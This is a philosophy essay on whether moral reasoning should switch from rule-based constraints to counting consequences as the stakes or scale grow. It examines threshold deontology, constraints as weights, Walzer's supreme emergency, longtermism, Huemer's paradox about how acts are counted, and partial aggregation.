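Williams's discussion also contains an argument that favours people who switch theories. Railton said that Juan acts wrongly when he pays the fare to visit Linda, though he is right to have the character that leads him to do so. Williams asks what "wrongly" adds, given that Juan thought as a man of his character would, that it is good he has that character, and that we do not want to bring up children to think differently. A utilitarian then has to want a world in which people, on occasions we can specify, give the wrong answer when they ask what they should do. Someone who changes the criterion of rightness along with the method avoids this strain, because she can say that Juan did the right thing. But Juan's fare raises the same problem as the $100, since it could have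 helped to dig a well, and she would still have to explain why her theory should take account of his marriage but not of the village.

The greatest difficulty Williams raises is psychological. He thinks utilitarians imagine that how a person reasons about what to do has no effect on her character, so that she can be warm and loyal and still set those dispositions aside whenever a calculation requires it. In his view, to think in a certain way about what to do is to be a certain kind of person. He allows that people can learn to keep promises and tell the truth in ways that, up to a point, make room for utilitarian exceptions, but he sees no reason to believe the same of many other dispositions we would want people to have.

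Williams was writing about dispositions that might have to give way at any time. The switcher asks for less, because her loyalty has to give way only at a boundary she knows in advance. Anna could learn not to promise her friends anything that depends on the budget, which is the kind of adjustment Williams thinks possible. She probably cannot learn to stop being fond of Ben at nine o'clock on Monday morning. Public bodies seem to agree, since their rules on conflicts of interest require an official to leave the room when her friend's case comes up, but not to forget the friendship.

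## Where should the change from rules to results happen?

Anna needs to know where the budget begins if she is to avoid promising her friends anything that depends on it. Anyone who switches theories by scale needs a boundary, and the one philosophers have worked on hardest is the threshold in threshold deontology, which lets us break constraints once enough is at stake. On this view, neither the number of people a decision affects nor the role of the person making it matters by itself. A council that changes the bin day for 50,000 residents is far from the threshold, while a private citizen who finds a bomb on a train may be well past it.

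### A line at a thousand lives

Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, imagines a bomb that can be disarmed only by killing an innocent bystander to reach a detonator inside him. If the bomb threatens 999 people, killing the bystander is wrong, even though the 999 will die. If it threatens 1,000, killing him is permissible, and on some versions of the view it is a duty. The constraint against killing settles the matter until the threshold is reached, at which point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "consequentialism takes over".

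Michael Moore and Larry Alexander, who wrote that encyclopedia article, disagree about the idea. Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture, and Alexander attacked the position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Moore compares the consequences to water rising behind a dam, which holds until the water reaches the top. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Samantha Brennan apply thresholds to rights. Thomson says that anyone who acts against a right infringes it, but only someone who does so wrongly violates it. Nagel suggested that killing one innocent person becomes permissible when it would prevent fifty deaths. Robert Nozick left open whether constraints still apply when breaking them would prevent a moral catastrophe, although he later wrote that he had imagined any such change as sudden.

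A deontologist who rejects thresholds has to treat constraints as absolute. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes, and few people can believe this when a city is about to be destroyed. Threshold deontologists can believe both that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five, and that Janik may kill the bystander to save a million.

### One more person in danger

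*Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) describes a case from Alexander in which torture is permitted only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb with 99 hostages, and the police are holding his innocent mother. They may not torture her, so they trick a man in a wheelchair into coming close to the bomb. Now 100 people will die, and the police may torture her. The terrorist gives in and everyone lives. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, because he already risked injury from the blast where he was before.

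Cook answers that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means of making the torture permissible. That seems right, but the case would still be odd if he had wandered in by accident. The danger to one more innocent person would be the best thing that could have happened to the other 99, and a disaster for the mother.

Any theory that gives definite verdicts will have cases where one more life changes the verdict. A utilitarian who ignores side effects is indifferent between killing one person and letting one die, but has a duty to kill one to save two. The utilitarian can explain this change, since two deaths are worse than one. A threshold deontologist whose threshold is a hundred lives has to explain why killing is justified to save a hundred people but not ninety-nine.

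Alexander also imagines 100 hostages hidden in separate places. The police begin the torture, and the terrorist tells them where to find one hostage. Only 99 are still in danger, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured someone to save a single life. Cook replies that the torture is permissible throughout because it will save 100 people in all, and that it would never have been permissible if the terrorist was only going to reveal where 50 of them were. This answers Alexander's version. But suppose that, halfway through, another officer finds one hostage by chance. The torture will now save only 99, so on Cook's account the police should never have started, and they must leave 99 people to die after the mother has already suffered half the planned torture.

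### Why there and not somewhere else?

Anthony Ellis raises a more general objection in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). In his example, terrorists will kill a hostage unless you murder somebody, and most deontologists think you must refuse. The terrorists then hijack a plane with 400 people on board and make the same demand, and most deontologists who accept exceptions think you may give in. The murder must therefore become right at some number of lives between one and 400. No reason seems to favour one number over the next, yet the number marks the difference between right and wrong, which cannot be arbitrary. Ellis thinks threshold deontologists are under pressure to accept all these claims, even though they cannot all be true.

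Ellis compares constraints with speed limits. We may forgive a driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. Nobody can say exactly how urgent the journey has to be, but we know how to think about it, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver is trying to save one. A deontologist cannot reason this way about killing. The constraint against it does not exist to reduce the number of deaths, so there is no common measure for weighing the constraint against the deaths. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters is easier to defend on this point, because a rule consequentialist can ask which definition of "disaster" would do the most good.

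One answer is that a wise person will judge each case. Ellis dismisses this as "bluff and rhetoric", since judgement needs considerations to work on and nobody has said how these ones bear on each other. That is too harsh, because people do compare unlike things, such as a career and a friendship, and sometimes get it right. In *Deontology*, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling defend a version of Ross's view, which relies on judgement. But judgements of this kind are rough, and nobody could claim to see by judgement alone that 1,000 lives are enough to justify the change and 999 are not.

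#### A vague line

Perhaps, then, the line is vague. No single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are plainly bald. Cook treats the vague area as a range, say from 50 to 100 lives, in which killing and refusing are both permissible. Beyond 100, killing becomes a duty.

Ellis had already argued that a vague boundary is no less arbitrary than a precise one. If it is arbitrary to put the change at 57, it is just as arbitrary to put it "roughly between 50 and 60", or between 7 and 20. Colours are different because people agree closely about what counts as red, and for colour words that agreement is enough.

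A similar dispute concerns moral status, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Many philosophers think a creature has moral status, or the highest grade of it, if it has enough of some capacity such as autonomy. When asked why the cutoff falls where it does, they reply that it is merely vague. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) argues that this reply fails for two reasons that carry over to constraints. A vague area has edges too, and we can ask the same question about them. Vagueness is also harder to accept when the stakes are high. A vague rule is fine for telling children to come in when it gets dark, but Janik needs to know whether he may kill somebody.

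A threshold deontologist can answer the complaint that nothing could distinguish 999 lives from 1,000 by saying that the threshold is vague, so nothing has to. But vagueness cannot settle a dispute between someone whose vague range runs from 40 to 60 lives and someone whose range runs from 800 to 1,200. They will disagree about every case in which 300 lives are at stake, and both will be sure of their answer.

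#### Asking people

Cook proposes using considered moral judgements to set the line. Researchers would present people with many cases and find the point at which, on average, they become unsure whether a killing is wrong, and the point at which they become sure it is right. Cook would do this separately for each culture and exclude absolutists and act consequentialists, because their intuitions depart from common sense.

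Alexander writes that even if nearly everyone's intuition settled on a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation before trusting it. Ellis adds that a person must be able to criticise the morality of her own group. Cook replies that she still can, and that the threshold may move as people reflect. He also thinks no deeper explanation is needed, because moderate deontology is only meant to organise common sense.

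We rely on intuition in most moral arguments, and here it gives good evidence that the change from rules to results happens somewhere above five lives and below a million. Within that range, a survey would mostly show what people happen to think, not where the line is. It would be hard to tell the bystander that Janik may kill him because of the average answer in one country, when the average across the border was higher.

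#### A line that rises with the wrong

The line can also rise with the seriousness of the wrong. On what Alexander and Moore call the sliding scale, it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. Brennan makes the same point by comparing killing someone with punching them on the nose. This explains why we may lie, but not kill, to save a single life.

Suppose that we may commit a wrong only if it prevents at least 1,000 times as much harm as it does, and that a death is as bad as 5,000 broken arms (also an invented figure). Then we may break someone's arm to save a life, which seems right. But we may not break one arm to prevent 999 broken arms, which is harder to believe. Perhaps the multiple should be smaller for lesser wrongs, but then we would have to justify each multiple instead of just one.

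### The constraint as a weight

We can draw the same line without assuming, as every reply so far does, that one way of thinking stops and another starts. Suppose that, however many lives are at stake, Janik counts each killing he commits as equal to *w* deaths and each death he fails to prevent as one. He may then kill *k* people to save *N* others if *N* is at least *k* × *w*. If *w* is 1,000 and there is one victim, he may not kill to save 999 people, may choose either way if he would save 1,000, and ought to kill to save 1,001. A utilitarian sets *w* at 1, and Nagel's example of fifty deaths suggests a *w* of 50.

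The difference between a weight and a change of theory becomes visible when there is more than one victim.

| People saved | People killed | If results alone count from 1,000 lives | If each killing counts as 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong, by 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Right, with 999 fewer deaths | Permissible, a tie |
| 1,000 | 2 | Right, with 998 fewer deaths | Wrong, by 1,000 |
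| 1,000 | 999 | Right, with 1 fewer death | Wrong, by 998,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | Right, with 1,998 fewer deaths | Permissible, a tie |

If only results count above a threshold of 1,000 lives, Janik may not kill one person to save 999, but he may kill 999 people to save 1,000. No threshold deontologist wants that. One fix is to require 1,000 lives saved for each victim. Alexander assumes a per-victim requirement like this in a case where the police torture a terrorist's brother and sister to save 100 people, which justifies torturing only one of them. But if the number of victims still matters, the constraint still applies above the threshold, and consequentialism has not taken over.

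The weight also applies to the hostage case. With 99 hostages, doing nothing leads to 99 deaths, while torturing the mother counts as 100. Luring the man in the wheelchair and then torturing her also counts as 100, plus whatever is wrong with luring him, so the police gain nothing by the trick if they consider the whole plan. If he wanders in by accident, doing nothing leads to exactly one more death. If an officer finds a hostage when half the torture is over, the remaining half counts as about 50 deaths, fewer than the 99 it would prevent, so the police may continue.

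This remains a constraint only if the extra weight applies to Janik's own acts alone. If every killing counted as 1,000 deaths no matter who committed it, he ought to kill one person to stop two murderers from killing one victim each, since 2,000 is more than 1,000. Deontologists deny this. Alexander and Moore note that sliding-scale threshold deontology gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism that weights the agent's own acts more heavily, and they see this as a threat to the view. Saul Smilansky thinks that anyone who sometimes lets consequences override rules is a pluralist and should say so. Cook insists that a theory with a ratio of fifty to one is still deontological.

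For someone who wants to switch theories by scale, the structure of the view matters more than its label. A person who uses a weight is a moderate pluralist in Wenz's sense, who applies the same principles to every case. She acts like a rule-follower when little is at stake and like a utilitarian when a great deal is, but her criterion of rightness never changes.

A weight still needs a number, and Ellis can ask why it should be 1,000 and not fifty, but less now depends on the answer. The 2025 paper on moral status concludes that we cannot avoid arbitrary thresholds and should therefore make the step across them small, so that large differences reflect distance from the line. A weight does this, because saving 999 people and saving 1,000 differ by one life, and the case for killing grows steadily after that. Shelly Kagan goes further about moral status. He finds any sharp cutoff unjustified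 and gives some standing to any being with any autonomy at all. Similarly, every endangered life counts towards overriding the constraint, starting with the first. None of this helps the bystander much, because Janik still has to choose whether to kill him.

### Does the constraint still count above the line?

Alexander objects that once the consequences pass the threshold, the people whose deaths would help become expendable resources. Some defenders of rights partly accept this. Walen (2021, *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*) allows that it may be permissible to use someone as a means, even if this kills him, when enough is at stake, but he places such cases outside "the space of rights".

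Johnson argues that the constraint never lapses. In Johnson's example, Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a charity, and Janik saves the same net number by killing the bystander to save 10,001. We would admire Claudia for acting with excitement and pride, but would worry about Janik if he felt the same way. He should hesitate, mourn and try to make amends. Johnson uses the philosopher Stephen de Wijze's term "tragic-remorse" for what Janik ought to feel, which includes guilt and anguish but not the thought that he should have acted differently. Walzer holds that a leader with dirty hands does wrong in doing right, while Johnson denies that Janik does wrong at all, but Walzer and Johnson agree that the victim's claim remains.

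This is a good answer to Alexander, but it also counts against using threshold deontology as a model for switching theories. A person who had really changed to consequentialism at 1,000 lives would have no more reason for remorse than Claudia.

Johnson also tries to show that respect for persons requires a threshold. To respect the 10,001, Janik has to take them into account, and Johnson thinks he does so sincerely only if danger to some number of people would change what he does. An absolutist could object that the danger to the 10,001 already changes what Janik does, since he would spend his fortune or risk his own life for them and refuses only to kill. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a threshold of ten lives as well as one of ten million. Johnson leaves the location of the threshold to reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until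 they fit.

Johnson is wary of treating the constraint as a weight to set against welfare. If the two were comparable, Johnson says, we should feel much the same whichever was outweighed, yet someone who refuses to murder one person to save two need not feel responsible for the two deaths. But a weight that applies only to a person's own killings already distinguishes what he does to someone from what he fails to prevent, so it is no surprise if he feels differently about them too.

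### Supreme emergency

Walzer gave the best-known account of a threshold in real events in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had almost no way to strike at Germany except with bombers, which could rarely hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer believed in the rules of war, and deliberately killing civilians is among the gravest breaches of them. He nevertheless thought Britain could be justified in bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close, because that would have been far worse than an ordinary defeat. He called a danger that is both imminent and of this exceptional kind a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill.

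By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Walzer thought the emergency had passed. The bombing continued and grew. Most of the German civilians it killed, including those in Dresden in February 1945, died after the period in which he thought it could be justified.

Walzer's threshold isn't a number of lives, so he doesn't have to explain why it isn't one life lower. He still has to say how close and how terrible a defeat must be. The history also shows a practical problem missing from the bomb and hostage examples, where Janik acts once and the case is over. A government that crosses a threshold builds the aircraft, trains the crews and gets used to the work, and someone has to notice when the reason for it has gone. A deontologist therefore has good reason to demand that any such permission have an end date.

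Walzer also gave political communities more latitude than individuals. In his view, a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save her own life, but he was inclined to think, with some hesitation, that a state's leaders may override the rights of innocent people to save their community. His threshold therefore depends on the agent's role as well as the stakes, and that needs a separate argument. If the community's survival matters because of the people in it, then whether the bombing is justified should depend on how many of them there are and what would happen to them, not on who gives the order.

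### When the stakes are the whole future

A threshold that only a world war can reach will not affect most people's decisions. But some philosophers think that stakes this large arise every day. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what we should do, because there may be so many people still to come. To persuade readers who are not consequentialists, they appeal to the size of the stakes.

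In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen responds to a strong version of this argument, which he calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when the difference in value between our options is great enough, constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant by comparison, and we should do whatever is best. If this principle is true, we should all become consequentialists about anything that could affect the far future.

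A fixed weight seems to lead to the same conclusion. Suppose 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, and killing one innocent person would reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. On average that saves 10,000 lives, ten times the 1,000 needed to justify killing one. Someone who accepts the weight and this calculation should kill the person, and it would not be hard to think of a killing with that small a chance of preventing extinction. This is a serious objection to using a fixed weight without further limits.

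Brennan's account of rights contains such a limit. The total at stake must be large enough, and each person's gain counts towards it only if it meets a minimum. Preventing minor headaches, however many, could not justify a killing. If a one-in-ten-billion improvement in a future person's prospects is below the minimum, 100 trillion such improvements would add nothing to the total. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with views that restrict aggregation in this way, and that longtermists would do better to challenge those views than to accommodate them.

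Brennan allows harming one person to help others only if at least one beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim. Cook points out that if we could save a million people's thumbs by removing one person's arm, the thumbs would count for nothing until somebody else's arm was in danger too, and would then count in full. One more endangered person would make a wrong act right.

Mogensen has a different reply, based on the non-identity problem. Policies that shape the far future usually also affect when and with whom people have children, and so who is born. Most people in a better future would not have existed in a worse one, so we can rarely say that we have benefited them or rescued them from anything. A deontologist who focuses on what we owe to particular people can therefore accept that one future is far better than another without accepting a duty to bring it about.

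The cases that make thresholds believable also involve near certainty. Nagel thought we should keep to absolute restrictions unless the opposing considerations were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", and Walzer insisted on imminent danger. A moderate deontologist can allow Janik to kill when the bomb is in front of him and refuse to let anybody kill for a one-in-ten-billion chance. But she must then decide how sure is sure enough, and risk thresholds look arbitrary too. Tarsney says this in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* about the thresholds proposed for uncertain constraints.

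Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 argument is more cautious than the principle Mogensen attacks. It applies only when some options are much better than the rest, choosing one of them requires a comparatively small personal sacrifice, and, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* puts it, the actions "do not violate any serious moral constraints". *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this argument extremely modest because moderate deontologists let high stakes override even serious constraints.

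With that restriction in place, the argument is mostly about options, such as the freedom to spend a Saturday at the beach. Alexander and Moore report that options may have thresholds too, in which case Anna would have to cancel her trip if 1,000 people would drown unless she stayed home to raise the alarm. If the future is as large as longtermists think, she may have to give up many Saturdays and some of her salary. She could accept this and still be certain that she may not kill the bystander for a tiny chance of helping people who might live a million years from now.

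## Does the verdict change when one large decision is split into small ones?

If Anna helps at a food bank every Saturday for forty years, we could describe this as one large sacrifice or about 2,000 small ones. Act individuation is the question of whether a stretch of behaviour counts as one act or several. The answer rarely matters in ordinary life, but it matters to someone who switches moral theories by scale, because the size of a decision depends on how much we count as part of it. If Anna decides each Friday whether to help the next day, she makes many small private decisions, which she judges by her promises and friendships. If she decides at twenty-five to help every week until she retires, she settles where thousands of meals will come from, and she might think she should judge that decision by the total good.

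Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that no moral verdict should depend on how we count acts. He calls this principle Individuation Independence and compares it to Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball with string. If the two balls are now one heavier object, they should fall faster than the cannon ball alone. If they are still two objects, the lighter ball should slow the heavier one down. They can't do both, so a theory that makes the speed depend on how we count the objects must be wrong. Huemer thinks we should reject a moral theory for the same reason if it makes permissibility depend on whether somebody performed one act or two.

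### Two dials in a prison

Huemer uses this principle against what he calls Weak Deontology, the view that at least one way of harming people is wrong even when it produces a greater but comparable benefit for someone else. People who hold this view can disagree about whether saving enough lives would justify the harm, so a threshold for extreme cases does not affect his argument.

In his main example, Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric shocks. She cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first adds one unit to A's pain and takes two units off B's, and the second does the reverse. If both prisoners start at level 3, the first dial leaves A at 4 and B at 1, and the second then brings both to 2.

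| What Mary does | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turns the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both dials | +1 | +1 |

When Mary turns the first dial, she hurts A, who does not deserve it, and uses his pain to relieve B's. A weak deontologist has to call this wrong. If she then turns the second dial, she does the same to B, who does not deserve it either. Yet both prisoners end up better off and nobody else is affected. If a single dial had produced the same result, hardly anyone would object to her turning it.

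Huemer derives a contradiction using a principle he calls Two Wrongs. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second thing given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. The phrase "given that" handles cases like Sam's. To defuse a bomb, Sam has to cut a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment, and cutting only one would set the bomb off. Given that he is cutting the red wire, he ought to cut the blue one, so the principle does not forbid him to cut both. Mary's dials do not interact in this way, since turning each does the same harm and the same good whether or not she turns the other. If each turn is wrong, Two Wrongs implies that turning both is wrong. Huemer thinks it plainly isn't, and concludes that weak deontology is false.

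### Consent, compensation and plans

Many deontologists would say that the verdict depends on whether the prisoners consent. A might agree to the first dial if Mary also turns the second, and B might agree to the second if she also turns the first. Neither turn would then wrong anyone. Huemer accepts this, but points out that the prisoners might refuse. A might be so indignant about the torture that he agrees only to what is best for him, which is for Mary to turn the second dial but not the first. This need not be irrational. Someone who would rather have a mugger punch him than shoot him does not consent to the punch. If B is just as indignant, a theory based on consent forbids Mary to touch either dial, although both prisoners would rather she turned both than neither.

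One could object that the second turn does not harm B, because B's pain is lower at the end than at the start. Huemer replies with the case of Jane, a sadist who finds a torture machine breaking down, so that the victim's pain is steadily falling. She turns up the current to slow the fall. The victim still ends up in less pain than before, but nobody would deny that Jane harmed him.

Huemer rejects the reply that the second turn compensates A for the first, because we may not compensate one victim at the expense of another innocent person. A thief who has taken $100 from one person may not take $50 from a second to pay the first one back. Huemer also borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a doctor poisons five patients, repents, and can save them only by killing a healthy patient for his organs. The doctor owes the five a great deal, but he still may not kill the sixth.

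The most promising reply is that the constraint does not apply to an act if it is part of a set of acts that together benefit everyone they affect. Huemer objects that deontologists have no independent reason to say this. He also imagines that Mary finds A already in more pain than B and cannot remember whether she or another guard caused it. He thinks it would be strange if she had to investigate before she knew whether she was allowed to help A at B's expense. In another version, she turns only the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later she finds the same two men in another prison and turns the second. Most deontologists would say that she acts wrongly both times, and Huemer sees no reason why shortening the gap to one second should matter.

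That is his best argument, but a deontologist can resist it. What we may take from people often depends on the past. Someone who can't remember whether she lent a friend $100 has to find out before she takes $100 from the friend. Mary's plan also seems relevant. If she turns the first dial as half of a plan that she can finish, she can justify her action to each prisoner, whereas the Mary who leaves her job has no such plan. The verdict then depends on a fact about Mary, not on how we count her acts. She needs to be sure that she can turn the second dial, since a power cut after the first turn would leave A worse off. Huemer thinks that consequentialism offers the only natural way out, though he admits that its other implications, such as killing one patient to save five, will remain hard to believe.

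The weight that lets Janik kill only to save a thousand people does not solve Mary's problem. If she counts each unit of pain she inflicts as ten, each turn scores 2 − 10 = −8 and the two together score −16, so she may not help the prisoners at all. She could apply the weight only to the harm that remains once she has finished, but then she would again be judging the plan as a whole.

### Ten thousand boilers

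Mary's plan helps both people it affects. But large decisions usually leave some people worse off, which creates a problem for people who switch theories by scale but not for other deontologists.

Suppose Dan's boiler will leak unless somebody spends $100 on it today, and the leak would cost him $150. Erica can get the money by taking it from Carla's bank account without permission. Someone who judges small decisions by rules will say this is theft and Erica may not do it, although it would reduce the total loss by $50. Now suppose Erica can do the same for 10,000 pairs of people, taking $1 million and preventing losses of $1.5 million. Someone who judges large decisions by totals will say she may do it, and perhaps that she must.

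If Erica makes the 10,000 transfers one at a time, each is a small decision that affects two people, and each is wrong whether or not she makes the others. If she writes a program that makes the same transfers when she presses a key, she makes one large decision, and it is right, even though the same people lose and gain the same amounts. The verdict therefore depends on how we group the acts, which violates Individuation Independence, and 10,000 wrongs add up to a right, which violates Two Wrongs. A utilitarian avoids this by approving of every transfer, and an ordinary deontologist avoids it by condemning the large decision as well as the small ones.

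A definite boundary makes the result look stranger. Suppose a decision counts as large once it affects 1,000 people, and each of Erica's transfers affects two. After 499 transfers she has committed 499 thefts, but after one more she has carried out a programme worth approving. Carla, who lost her money first, would then no longer have a complaint against Erica, because of what Erica had since done to strangers.

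A person who switches theories by scale might try to fix the grouping in advance. If she counts all acts of the same kind together, however far apart they are, almost everything becomes large. Anna's promises would form one large decision about how to treat other people over a lifetime, and rules would no longer apply to anything. If she counts every payment separately, almost everything becomes small, since governments also pay people one at a time. She could instead measure scale by how much each person stands to lose, which does not depend on grouping because Carla loses $100 however many other people do. But then she has no reason to treat the programme differently from a single theft.

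A single decision can also lead to acts by many other people. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, a blog post based on Huemer's paradox, replaces Mary with two people, each of whom will relieve one victim's pain by causing the other less pain. They can act only if somebody else presses a button. Pressing it leaves both victims better off, but its only effect is to enable two acts that a deontologist considers seriously wrong. Similarly, in government, a minister might sign one order and 10,000 clerks might each move $100. If every clerk acts wrongly, it is hard to see how the minister could be right to sign.

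One reader of the post replied that utilitarians face the same difficulty. Suppose two groups boycott a restaurant to make it buy cage-free eggs. Either boycott alone would fail and only cost the restaurant money it would have spent on smaller improvements for its hens, but the two together would succeed. Each boycott seems bad on its own, yet the pair is good. But the boycotts are like Sam's wires, because each does good if the other takes place. Carla's case is different, because her loss does not become a gain when Erica takes money from someone else.

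### Is a public programme more than a sum of private acts?

The best defence of the programme is that taking $100 from Carla under a tax law is a different act from stealing it, as Erica does, even if Dan gets the same repair. A tax law is general and impartial, and Carla can challenge her bill in court or vote against the people who passed the law. Erica gives her none of these protections. Nagel denied that we could build a tax system out of acts that private people may perform, and these differences show why someone might agree with him.

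To find out whether this defends switching by scale, we can vary the size of the decision and the authority behind it separately.

| Who takes the money | One pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erica, on her own authority | Wrong | Wrong |
| A state, under a general and impartial law | Permissible | Permissible |

Going from one pair of people to 10,000 does not change the verdict on the law or on Erica. Suppose that in a mild year only Dan's boiler is at risk, so the law moves $100 from one taxpayer to one claimant. That seems no worse than what the same law does in a year with 10,000 claims, because a law can be general even if it applies to only one person. Erica gains no authority by robbing more people, and if anything we would think worse of her.

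The reply works for the many people who accept taxes and condemn theft. They don't violate Individuation Independence, because however many payments we split a lawful programme into, each is still lawful. But the reply bases the difference between taxes and theft on the public role, not on the number of people. So it doesn't help someone who thinks that numbers alone justify a change of theory, or who wants to judge large private decisions by totals, such as the rich woman's decision to leave her fortune to malaria research.

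Neither the reply nor Goodin's case for impartial officials shows that officials should go by totals. The reply also doesn't imply that every general and impartial law is permissible, since a law that took a kidney from every tenth adult could be general and impartial and still be wrong.

Anna can apply the same test to the health budget. On Alan Williams's figures, ending one patient's dialysis would free £66,000, lose six QALYs and gain 88 for people waiting for hip replacements. Closing the unit would end treatment for about seventeen patients, with the same loss and gain for each. She would act in her public role either way, so appealing to that role gives her no reason to refuse the first and approve the second. If she could not bring herself to end one patient's treatment for the sake of 88 QALYs, she needs some other reason to end it for all seventeen in a single budget decision.

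### Risks that add up

Grouping also affects decisions in which an agent might be wronging somebody. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers the belief that it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, whatever good it would do. Courts are never certain whether a defendant is innocent, so they could punish nobody if any chance of innocence ruled out punishment. But if only certainty of innocence ruled it out, the prohibition would almost never apply. The natural compromise is to let a court convict only if the chance of innocence is below some limit, say 5 percent.

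Suppose that two defendants in separate trials each have a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent. If a court may accept a 4 percent risk of convicting an innocent person but not a 7.84 percent risk, it may convict either defendant, whatever it decides about the other. But if we treat the two convictions as one act, the court may not perform it. In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of objection to absolute prohibitions, using the example of shooting a skier who is endangering several people but may not mean to.

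We could apply the limit to the whole sequence of convictions, but Huemer shows that no real court system could comply. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005 percent, a thousandth of the limit. After a million convictions they will still have punished about fifty innocent people, and the chance that they have punished none is practically zero. If the limit instead covers only the risks each juror has taken, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence will need more evidence in her next trial than a first-time juror sitting beside her.

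Another solution is to limit the risk to each individual. A court system could stay within this limit, since each innocent person runs only a small risk of conviction. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than he takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 percent chance that all of them are civilians. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10 percent per person, he may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy the city.

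A limit on risk can also give different verdicts depending on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile with a 0.4 percent chance of hitting civilians. Both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile goes wrong, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he may not fire. Doris's missile has a 0.2 percent chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.2 percent chance of hitting another with 101. She ignores both outcomes and fires, although she puts as many lives at risk on average as Boris would.

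Huemer suggests giving up absolute prohibitions and giving each reason a finite weight, multiplied by the probability that it applies. If punishing an innocent person counts against an act with weight *W*, then a 4 percent chance of doing so counts as 0.04*W*, and two such chances count as 0.08*W*. The total is the same whether the court adds them up one at a time or all together. This is an advantage of weighing constraints over switching theories at a threshold, even though weighing could not solve Mary's problem with the dials.

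### Headaches and lives

The same kind of argument threatens views that restrict aggregation. Partial aggregation is the view that many smaller harms can outweigh a greater one, but only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. For example, enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death, but no number of migraines could. Horton argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that no adequate view of this sort is possible. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* sets out the argument in three cases.

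In the first case, someone can cure a stranger's headache by snapping her fingers, with a one-in-a-billion chance that another person will die. She should snap them, since people run risks like that whenever they drive to the chemist for aspirin. In the second, a snap will cure a billion headaches and kill one random person for certain. According to partial aggregation, she should not snap. In the third, she walks down a corridor past a billion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a lottery ticket, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. Pressing any one button is equivalent to snapping in the first case, so she should press it, but pressing all of them is equivalent to snapping in the second, so she should not press them all.

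Wu shows that the puzzle arises even without risk. Suppose someone must choose whom to save on three successive days, and that twenty arms outweigh a life, twenty fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life.

| Day | The choice | Whom partial aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

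She saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers by following the right-hand column, half as many of each as she would have saved by choosing the other way each day.

Wu thinks we have to decide whether morality judges each choice by the people it affects or judges the whole plan, and that the puzzle arises only if we insist on both. Wu does not conclude that partial aggregation is false. Other reasonable attitudes cause the same problem. Someone might find coffee and tea so hard to compare that adding a dollar to one doesn't make it the better option. On Monday she chooses tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday she chooses coffee over tea plus a dollar. Neither choice was a mistake, but the opposite choices would also have given her one of each drink, plus two dollars.

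Horton objects to both ways of judging. If we judge each day separately, a person should save the larger group if she can do it all at once on Monday, but the smaller group if she has to choose day by day. If we judge the whole plan, what she should do on Monday depends on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu answers that each objection assumes the other way of judging. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to a related argument of Horton's, accepts that combining two losing groups can turn them into the winning group, but denies that this is devastating.

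It seems better for a ministry to judge its whole plan, because it knows that more decisions are coming and it would be hard to defend a year's work that saved half as many people as it could have. A passer-by who meets one emergency and does not expect another has no plan to judge. Large organisations therefore have a reason to consider their decisions together, but only because they can foresee them, and they would use the same moral theory as the passer-by.

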